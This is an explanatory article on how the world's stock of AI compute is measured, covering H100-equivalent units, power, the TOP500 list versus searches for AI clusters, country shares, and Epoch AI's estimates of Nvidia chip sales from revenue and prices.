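# The World's Stock of AI Compute and Who Holds It

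## What is counted and in which units

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Researchers and governments try to measure it because it limits who can build the most capable models and how many people can use them at once. Nobody keeps a complete register of these chips, so researchers piece together estimates from company accounts, customs records, satellite images and building permits. Many of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Published figures often disagree, partly because the estimates are uncertain, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from using different units or different definitions of "having" a chip.

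### The chips and the companies

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called parameters. Running the model mostly consists of multiplying large grids of these numbers together (matrix multiplication), as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. An AI chip, or accelerator, does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does relatively few. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, a design first used for video games) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and demand for them exceeds supply.

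Developers use AI chips both to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. During training, the computer repeatedly runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters. Inference uses the same kind of arithmetic. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token requires a new pass through the parameters. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations to write that token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Many chips can do both jobs, so one cannot tell from a count of chips how much capacity goes to each.

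These counts often refer to three kinds of company. Hyperscalers are the largest data-center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. The categories overlap, since Google DeepMind is part of a hyperscaler. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the compute they use.

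### Sold, operating, owned, located, used

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Sold | Chips that a maker has delivered to buyers or, if it makes chips for itself, to its own data centers |
| Operating | Delivered chips that someone has installed, powered and switched on |
| Owned | Chips that belong to a given company or government, wherever they stand |
| Located | Chips that stand in a given country, whoever owns them |
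| Used | Chips that do a given developer's work, whether it owns or rents them |

Amazon designed the Trainium chips in the data center it built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns these chips and Anthropic uses them, so they count toward Amazon's total in a table of owners and Anthropic's total in a table of users. Adding the two tables together would count them twice.

The gap between sold and operating compute comes mostly from the delay between a chip's sale and its use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments by the main chip designers, is meant to count chips that are ready to install, and some of those will wait in a warehouse or an unfinished building. The database also does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI thinks this matters little, because the stock grows so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of it.

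AI compute can be counted by who holds it or by where it is located. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of global compute has landed in the United States since 2022. The two shares are close by coincidence, and they cover different chips. A Microsoft chip in Ireland counts only toward the first, and a CoreWeave chip in Texas only toward the second.

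### Operations per second and number formats

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these a chip can do each second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rate of about 2,000 trillion (2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) FLOP/s when the numbers are stored in few bits.

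A chip's rate depends on how many bits (0s or 1s) it uses for each number. A 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Longer formats are more precise but take more storage and computing. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a catalog of over 180 accelerators, notes that developers have been moving toward shorter ones. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak rate. The H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8.

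Manufacturers also quote "sparse" ratings. If a developer sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern, Nvidia's chips can skip the zeros, which doubles the rating to about 4,000 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 8 bits. A dense rating assumes that the chip does every multiplication. Comparing one chip's sparse rating with another's dense rating therefore overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of two.

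### The H100-equivalent

To add up different chips, researchers convert each into a number of H100s. The definition in *AI Chip Sales* is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit rate ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit rate)

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under US export controls. It rates the chip at 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so one million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100e. By this measure, a million TPUv7s have about fifteen times the computing power of a million H20s, so a headline that gives a number of chips without naming the model can be off by that much.

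Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that major labs now widely use them for both inference and training. It adds that another choice would rarely change the ratios between chips much, since most chips speed up by similar factors as the numbers get shorter. 4-bit formats are an exception. Nvidia's B200 reaches 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode. A developer who can work in 4 bits therefore gets about four and a half times an H100's best rate from a B200, roughly double the 8-bit ratio.

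### Power as a unit

Companies often announce data center capacity in gigawatts, and power is hard to hide, so it serves as a second measure of compute. It can be counted for the chips alone or for the whole facility. A chip's rated power is the most it can draw continuously, which is 700 watts for an H100. Facility power covers everything in the data center, including servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI puts it at roughly twice the chips' total rated power.

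By that rule, an H100 needs about 1,400 watts of facility power, so one gigawatt can power about 700,000 of them. The New Carlisle site can serve as a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, or just under 1,600 watts per H100e. Dividing the 1.1 gigawatts by the chip's rated power alone would give almost 1.6 million H100s, more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

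Newer chips do more operations per watt, so the amount of compute a gigawatt supports also changes from year to year. OpenAI tripled its data-center power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew around fourfold each year. By that estimate, each gigawatt supported about a third more compute than the year before. Converting gigawatts into H100e therefore requires knowing which chips a data center uses.

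### What peak ratings leave out

H100e is based on a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic rate, measured in FLOP/s. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on forecasting, divides chip performance into logic, memory and interconnect, and FLOP/s covers only logic. Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate and most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Even in training, real workloads reach only part of the peak rate, a share called utilization.

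Inference has two stages, which Schreiber, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains strain different parts of the chip. The speed of reading the user's prompt depends mostly on arithmetic, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. The speed of writing the answer depends on memory, because the chip must fetch the parameters again for each new token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* works out the limit for an H100, which holds 80 gigabytes of memory and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second. One complete read takes 24 milliseconds, so a model that fills the memory can give a single user at most 42 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one such token, at 8 bits per parameter, would take less than a tenth of a millisecond. The chip's multipliers sit idle for the rest of the time unless the operator serves many users from the same read.

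The H20's rating of 0.15 H100e understates how well it generates long answers. Its memory delivers about 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's, so it can match or beat the H100 at this task.

AI agents make the problem worse. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or a code editor, and each step adds to the text the model must take into account at the next. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, showing that agents consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. To avoid reprocessing all the text at each step, the chip stores intermediate results in the KV cache. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) explains that this cache takes up the same scarce high-bandwidth memory as the model's parameters. Each conversation also needs its own cache,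 so serving many users at once does not reduce the memory needed for each. Koparkar and Elmeleegy both write for Nvidia, which sells chips, but the mechanism is not in dispute. By August 2026, agent workloads of this kind dominated inference traffic, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

For large models, the speed of the links between chips also matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 800 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server of eight H100s. The operator has to split the model across servers, and data moves much more slowly between servers than within one. Nvidia's newer GB300 chips come in racks that link 72 chips as tightly as the older servers link eight.

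### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, an alternative to FLOP/s for measuring inference performance (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index models how much of a fixed agent workload each type of chip can serve, taking into account the chip's memory and communication links as well as its arithmetic. Scores are in GB300 equivalents because the GB300 is the reference chip.

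The workload must be fixed because speed for each user trades off against total output, so the same machine can appear to have very different capacities. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of Nvidia's latest rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated about 48,900 tokens per second in total, or 32 per user. With five requests, it generated about 800 in total, or 161 per user.

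Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the agent capacity of an H100 on the index, though only 2.5 times its 8-bit rate. Part of the gain comes from the links between chips. The same generation of silicon scores about 1.9 times as high per chip in the 72-chip rack as in groups of eight. A company with 400,000 GB300s therefore holds the same amount of compute in H100e as a company with one million H100s, but could serve about ten times as many agents.

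Li then combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and found that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. The difference comes from the changing mix of chips. If, to use invented shares, the only chips were H100s and GB300s, GB300s might go from a quarter of all 8-bit compute to a little over half. Each H100e of GB300 does ten times the agent work of an H100, so the average H100e would become about 1.8 times as useful for agents, and total agent capacity would grow by 2.6 × 1.8, or about 4.6 times.

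The factor of 25 is uncertain because it comes from a model of the chips and one chosen workload, and results from real machines vary widely around it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, measures how many agents a system can support at once. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. That is a factor of about 41, and it would presumably be higher against an older chip with the H100's memory. On a different benchmark, Nvidia found that the GB300's advantage over the H200 per megawatt reached 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 80 times with Kimi K3, a larger model. These are a vendor's best cases, but they all suggest a gap far larger than a factor of 2.5, and its exact size depends on which model the chips are serving.

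Software can also change how many tokens the same hardware produces. Nexithon Technologies reports that when the storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius ran coding agents on a single eight-chip server, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour after they added a shared store for old context. Without the store, 60% of the prompt processing was repeated work on text the server had already processed. This gain could not have been predicted from chip specifications. However, an H100e figure requires only a data sheet and a chip count, so it is practical for adding up a world stock whose owners seldom disclose what they run on it.

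## The TOP500 list and the move to tracking AI clusters

For three decades, people usually compared countries' computing power using the TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Its organizers drew up the first list in 1993 for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany, and did not plan to repeat it, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). They compiled another later that year, found the comparison useful, and have updated the list every June and November since.

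Entry to the TOP500 list is voluntary. An owner runs a benchmark called Linpack, in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations, and submits the number of operations per second it sustained. Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, which suit scientific simulations because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. For most of the list's history, the largest computers mainly ran simulations.

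The ten leading systems on the latest list, which TOP500 (2026) published in November, are the same as in June. Only the first five reach one exaflop/s, or 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second:

| Rank | System | Country | Linpack score, 64-bit (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 |
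| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 |

LineShine is in Shenzhen and uses Chinese-designed processors. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) says that its Linpack run solved about 37.6 million equations at once. Solving *n* equations takes roughly two-thirds of *n*<sup>3</sup> operations, so at 2.198 exaflop/s the run must have lasted about four and a half hours.

### Why the list lost touch with AI

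Few companies want to take a commercial AI cluster (many AI chips on a fast network, so they can work on one task) away from its work for that long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason companies seldom enter the list. It also suggests that companies prefer to keep competitors uncertain about their largest systems. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only cloud company's machine in the top ten. Its peak 8-bit rate equals about 15,000 H100e, while Epoch AI puts Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta at 370,000 H100e in October 2025.

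Linpack also measures the wrong arithmetic for AI, which mostly uses 16-bit or shorter numbers. A machine's speed in one format was a fair guide to its speed in the others until chip designers added circuits specialized for short formats. Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Linpack scores, 0.56 and 0.44 exaflop/s, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no AI chips.

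The choice of precision changes the order at the top of the list. LineShine ranks first and El Capitan second, but El Capitan has about four times LineShine's 16-bit capacity. LineShine's theoretical peak at 16 bits is 11 exaflop/s, while El Capitan's is about 44, based on a comparison that Pilz and colleagues make with a known AI cluster.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, call Colossus 2 in Tennessee the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.1 million H100e from July 2026. LineShine's peak of 40 × 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations per second equals about 20,000 H100e, so Colossus 2 is more than fifty times as large at 8 bits. At 16 bits the ratio is about a hundred, if Colossus 2's chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. Colossus 2 is not in the TOP500's top ten. (By power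 it comes second, with 946 megawatts for its computing equipment against 1,037 at New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).)

China's absence also distorted the list. In late 2019 China had 227 of the 500 systems and the United States had 118, as CDRinfo reported. Around that time, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions on the companies and centers behind them. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) notes that China is known to have several exascale machines that never appeared on the list. By June 2026 China had only 30 entries, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

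The market research firm IDC, which Pilz and colleagues use as a check, estimates that China's total 16-bit capacity grew almost tenfold between 2020 and 2024, even though the number of Chinese entries on the TOP500 list fell sharply. LineShine's first place is also a poor guide to China's AI compute. Experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) say it may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's standing in AI.

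### Searching for AI clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, was an attempt to build the missing list of AI supercomputers. The researchers, from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, looked for machines that owners or journalists had described publicly, instead of waiting for owners to submit them.

They counted a system if it used AI chips, stood on a single campus and, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the largest AI cluster at that time. In March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100e. Under the same rule, LineShine would only just qualify today, assuming its processors count as AI chips.

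The team ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in windows of 12 days. The searches returned over 20,000 web pages, from which the language model GPT-4o extracted about 2,500 possible systems that people then checked by hand. The team added systems from other sources, including the TOP500. Where a TOP500 entry listed only processor cores, the team divided the number of cores by the cores per chip to get a chip count. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China. The paper omits their methods because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had been censored or replaced with malware.

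This produced 501 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and 225 older ones. The researchers then removed planned systems, possible duplicates, doubtful reports and clusters that might be spread over several sites. That left 470 clusters for calculating country shares.

Many entries required some guesswork. An announcement might give the number of chips only as "thousands", and the recorded starting date is usually the date when someone first reported the system. Owners gave power figures for only 15% of the clusters. For the rest, the researchers multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to account for other equipment in the servers and network, and then by a factor for cooling and power losses. For Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, the calculation is 200,000 chips × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10, or about 310 megawatts. They estimated cost in a similar way from chip prices, and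 expect 90% of those estimates to be within a factor of three of the actual cost.

### How fast the largest clusters grew

The growth rates come from the 57 clusters that were among the world's ten largest when they started operating. The last two columns show the largest cluster at each end of the period.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 |
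|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 9 months | 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| AI chips | 1.6× | 18 months | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Power | 1.95× | 13 months | 13 MW | 300 MW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.92× | about a year | $200 million | $7 billion |

More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to the growth in performance. Power and cost grew at practically the same rate, and their doubling times differ only because of rounding. Most of the power figures are calculated from chip counts, so the power trend is not fully independent of them.

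For comparison, the top Linpack score rose by a factor of about 1.4 a year, from 0.093 exaflop/s in 2017 to 2.198 exaflop/s in 2026. The two rankings were closer as late as June 2023, when the largest AI cluster the researchers could find was Frontier, a US government machine that also led the TOP500.

The nine-month figure depends on where the trend starts. Colossus had 57 times the performance of Summit, which is growth of only 1.9 times a year, or a doubling about every 13 months. The fitted trend is steeper because it includes all the top-ten clusters, and Summit was far ahead of most of the others in 2019. Pilz and colleagues found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 well above their later trend, but had too little data from those years to include them. They acknowledge that including them would probably have lowered the growth rate for chip counts.

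More recent data suggest that growth has been faster than the paper's trend. The paper's extrapolation puts the largest cluster in June 2026 at about 500,000 H100e. This seems to allow for only twelve months of growth after March 2025, and fifteen months would give about 630,000. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus data center had reached 760,000 by late May. It also finds that the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

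Part of that acceleration may come from better detection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists a Meta system with 24,576 H100s as the largest cluster in June 2024. Epoch AI's newer record begins in August 2024 with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100e. If Google was already running most of those chips in June, the earlier search missed the world's largest cluster, which was about three times the size of Meta's.

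### Country shares from a small sample

In March 2025, clusters in the United States had about 75% of the 16-bit performance in the dataset and clusters in China had about 15%, which gave the United States nearly five times China's capacity. In H100e, the paper gives 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of almost eight. The gap is probably wider in H100e because the conversion uses the fastest format recorded for each system, and many Chinese systems have no 8-bit rating.

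The larger problem is that the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. Its country shares could still be right if it covered the same fraction of every country's capacity. But if it covered 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's, dividing each country's sampled capacity by its coverage would give the United States 63% of the world total and China 25%. If the American and Chinese coverage rates were swapped, the United States would have 84% and China 8%. Both cases are within the paper's range for overall coverage.

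Coverage varied by company and chip. The researchers found about 43% of Meta's reported H100s but only 5% of Google's and none of Amazon's or Apple's. They found less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Companies that build chips for themselves don't need to announce them to attract customers. Since most of these companies' data centers are probably in the United States, the gaps would make the estimated American share too low.

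The available checks on the dataset's coverage of China give conflicting results. The dataset covered 20% of China's 16-bit performance at the end of 2024, based on IDC's estimate of national capacity, a larger share than it covered of chips worldwide. But it listed none of the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia was thought to have sold there. At 0.15 H100e each, these would add up to 150,000 H100e, more than everything the dataset records for China. Some may be in clusters whose owners disclosed only total performance. Smuggled chips are even harder to find.

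Pilz and colleagues consider the country shares fairly robust, largely because of the comparison with IDC. They found no similar national total for the United States, so they could directly check only one side of the comparison between countries. Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that does not depend on owners announcing their clusters and puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States. This gives the US share some support, but China's 15% share is less certain.

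Changes over time are harder to trust than a single year's shares. In the dataset, China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, but the researchers were unsure whether the rise was real or came from their low coverage. The sample was so small then that Sunway OceanLight, the largest cluster they knew of in 2021, made up almost a third of China's recorded performance. Without it, China's share would have been closer to 31%. The researchers had little information about this cluster and were unsure whether its processors were AI chips.

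Missing American clusters could have had the same effect. The dataset's coverage of China, measured against IDC's figures, was 14% in 2020 and 12% in 2021, so the search had not become better at finding Chinese systems. If the 40% was an artifact, the more likely cause is that US companies were building clusters without announcing them. Coverage of China did improve later, doubling from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, which would roughly double China's measured share even if its actual share had not changed.

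Epoch AI now keeps a database of AI data centers that relies mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its coverage more balanced, so adding up its entries by country would not give reliable national shares.

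## Nvidia: from reported revenue to a number of chips

Searches for AI clusters miss most of the world's chips because the owners never announce them. Nvidia's revenue, by contrast, includes every chip it sells, whoever buys it and wherever it ends up. But Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, rarely discloses how many it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue and prices. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from Nvidia's quarterly results, uses executives' comments to split the revenue among chip types, and divides each type's revenue by an estimated average price.

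### Revenue from chips

Nvidia's data-center division sells all of the company's mainstream AI chips. Revenue from gaming chips and chips for self-driving cars goes to other divisions. Data-center revenue comes from compute and networking, which includes the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips. Epoch AI mostly ignores networking when counting chips.

| Nvidia fiscal year | Months covered (approximate) | Data-center revenue | Compute revenue |
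|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 2022 – January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | February 2023 – January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 – January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters | February – October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services. These brought in about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI subtracts only a few percent. Nvidia's cloud business mostly rents back chips it has already sold to other companies, so their sale is already included in hardware revenue. For fiscal 2025, subtracting $2 billion from $102.3 billion leaves about $100 billion of hardware revenue.

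### Dividing the revenue among chip types

Most of that $100 billion came from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200. Epoch AI counts these two together because they do arithmetic at the same rate and Nvidia does not report their sales separately. It counts the H20, the slower Hopper chip for China, on its own. The next generation, Blackwell, consists mainly of the B200 and the later B300.

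Nvidia does not regularly publish sales by chip type, but its executives give investors many hints. They reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of the total. The next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. Epoch AI uses comments like these to estimate that the H100 and H200 brought in roughly 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024. It estimates the H20's share at about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025, close to China's share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue.

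### Estimating prices

Prices are harder to determine because Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later the Financial Times quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $23,000. The H200 probably raised the average price. Its extra 61 gigabytes of memory cost Nvidia about $1,000. At a gross margin of 75%, the price is four times the cost, so the memory would add about $4,000.

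Epoch AI used a price range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. Its central price is the geometric mean of the two ends, about $28,200. For the H20, press reports clustered between $12,000 and $15,000, and a range of $10,000 to $15,000 gives a central price of $12,200.

Nvidia's customers mostly buy Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so the price per chip has to be derived from the price of a rack. SemiAnalysis puts a rack of B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Both prices include networking, which Nvidia reports separately, so Epoch AI uses a lower range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip. Epoch AI also estimated the price from the production cost of a B200, which is about $6,400. A margin of 75–80% would imply a price of $25,000 to $32,000, but Epoch AI gives this estimate less weight because nobody outside Nvidia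 knows the margin on a particular chip.

### A worked example for fiscal 2025

With the rounded shares, the calculation is:

- H100 and H200: $100 billion × 80% ÷ $28,200 = 2.8 million chips
- H20: $100 billion × 13% ÷ $12,200 = 1.1 million chips

These shares leave only $7 billion for everything else, although Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the last quarter alone. The 80% figure fits calendar 2024. Fiscal 2025 leaves out most of January 2024, before Blackwell was on sale, and includes most of January 2025, when sales were climbing fast. Taking $11 billion for Blackwell and $13 billion for the H20 leaves $76 billion for the H100 and H200:

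| Chip type | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $76 billion | $28,200 | 2.70 million | 1 | 2.70 million |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.07 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| Total | $100 billion | | 4.06 million | | 3.61 million |

Epoch AI does this quarter by quarter and then converts the results to calendar quarters. Epoch AI's figures for 2024, from a January 2026 run, come out close to the rough calculation:

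| Quarter of 2024 | H100 and H200 | H20 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 551,000 | 139,000 | – |
| April–June | 649,000 | 224,000 | – |
| July–September | 791,000 | 274,000 | – |
| October–December | 681,000 | 325,000 | 201,000 |
| Whole year, chips | 2.67 million | 0.96 million | 0.20 million |
| Whole year, H100e | 2.67 million | 0.14 million | 0.51 million |

Multiplying these counts by the average prices puts the H100 and H200 at about 87% of revenue in the middle two quarters and only 63% in the last one.

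H20s were a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold in 2024 but only 4% of the compute, while B200s were 5% of the chips and 15% of the compute. At average prices, buyers paid about $82,000 per H100e for H20s, $28,000 for H100s and $15,000 for B200s. H100e is based on arithmetic speed, so it understates the H20's value to its Chinese buyers, who also benefited from its fast memory.

An outside estimate supports the H20 count. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts believed Nvidia had shipped about one million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. That is roughly $12,000 each, close to the price Epoch AI uses. The analysts may also have calculated their count by dividing revenue by price, in which case the agreement is weak evidence.

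### Where the count can go wrong

Some of Nvidia's compute revenue comes from parts other than chips, because it sells some chips inside complete servers. In 2023 SemiAnalysis put the price of an eight-chip H100 server at about $270,000, of which $195,000 was for the chips. Dividing the full price by the price per chip would give 11 chips instead of eight. The effect on the total is much smaller, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers. According to one estimate from 2023, servers packaged by Nvidia made up a fifth of its data-center revenue, so the extra parts would account for about 6% of that revenue. Epoch AI set its price ranges somewhat higher to allow for this.

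Discounts could matter more. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-center revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If the customers behind half the revenue paid 20% less per chip than Epoch AI assumes, they received 25% more chips than estimated, and Epoch AI's total count is about 11% too low.

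Mistakes in the product mix affect total compute more than they affect the chip count. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the H100 to the B200 removes about 35,000 H100s and adds 27,000 B200s. The chip count falls by 8,000, but total compute rises by about 33,000 H100e.

The conversion from fiscal to calendar quarters mostly affects timing. Epoch AI assumes sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. About 70% of the quarter with the first reported Blackwell revenue fell in 2024, so about 70% of its Blackwell chips go into the 2024 count. Sales were rising steeply, so more of those chips probably shipped in January 2025 than this method assumes.

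Epoch AI also leaves out some chips, mainly the L40, a cheaper data-center chip that Nvidia released in early 2023. Nvidia's total still includes revenue from the L40, so the calculation converts it into H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At that year's H100 price, $2.5 billion would add about 80,000 H100s that do not exist, or 9% of Epoch AI's count for the year.

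All of this assumes that Nvidia's reported revenue is right. Estrada (2026) writes in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly investigating Nvidia's accounting. The focus of the investigation is unclear, and an investigation does not mean that Nvidia did anything wrong. Estrada also describes how Nvidia has helped startups get financing to buy its chips. This makes the underlying demand harder to judge, but it does not distort the count, because chips bought with guaranteed loans still belong in it. The count would be too high if Nvidia had booked revenue for chips it did not deliver.

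### How wide the intervals are

To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with prices and revenue shares drawn from its ranges. The interval covers the middle 90% of the results. For most chips in the database, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom.

Estimates of chip numbers for Nvidia's competitor AMD show how smaller uncertainties can combine to a factor of two. AMD does not usually report its AI chip revenue separately, so Epoch AI estimates it, at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for the second quarter of 2025, a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI puts the price of AMD's MI300X chip at $10,000 to $15,000, a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.4, but both errors are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. If they are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.9. Uncertainty about how the revenue divides among AMD's chips adds a little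 more, and Epoch AI's interval for the number of MI300X chips is 31,000 to 65,000, a factor of 2.1.

Nvidia's intervals are narrower because the company reports its compute revenue. For the third quarter of 2024, the interval for the H100 and H200 runs from 676,000 to 930,000 chips, a factor of 1.4. The price range alone accounts for a factor of 1.3. For the H20, whose price is less certain, the interval spans a factor of 1.7.

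### Checking the count against Huang's figures

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a rare set of chip totals at a company conference in Washington. He said that, excluding China, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion and had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs.

Nvidia's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs is 3 million chips by the usual count. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, and Nvidia counted each die as a GPU, according to the small print on Huang's slide. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) repeated the 6 million as "units" and compared an expected 20 million units of the new generation with 4 million Hoppers. Those 20 million units are 10 million whole chips, which is 2.5 times the number of Hoppers instead of five times.

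| Cumulative sales through October 2025, excluding China | Huang | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's figure, so the match between its estimate and that figure is not an independent test of those prices. In January 2026 it found a bug that had made its calculation use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug raised its estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had been.

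Blackwell is a better test, and Epoch AI's estimate for it is clearly low. Its 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, too few for rounding to explain the gap with the reported 6 million. Even adding up the top of Epoch AI's interval for every quarter gives only 2.97 million chips, when 6 million dies would make 3 million. It is also slightly unclear what period the 6 million covers. Epoch AI's figure and TrendForce's account both cover four quarters, but CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) describes the 6 million as shipments "so far this year". If CRN is right, the gap is wider, because about 200,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's count date from 2024.

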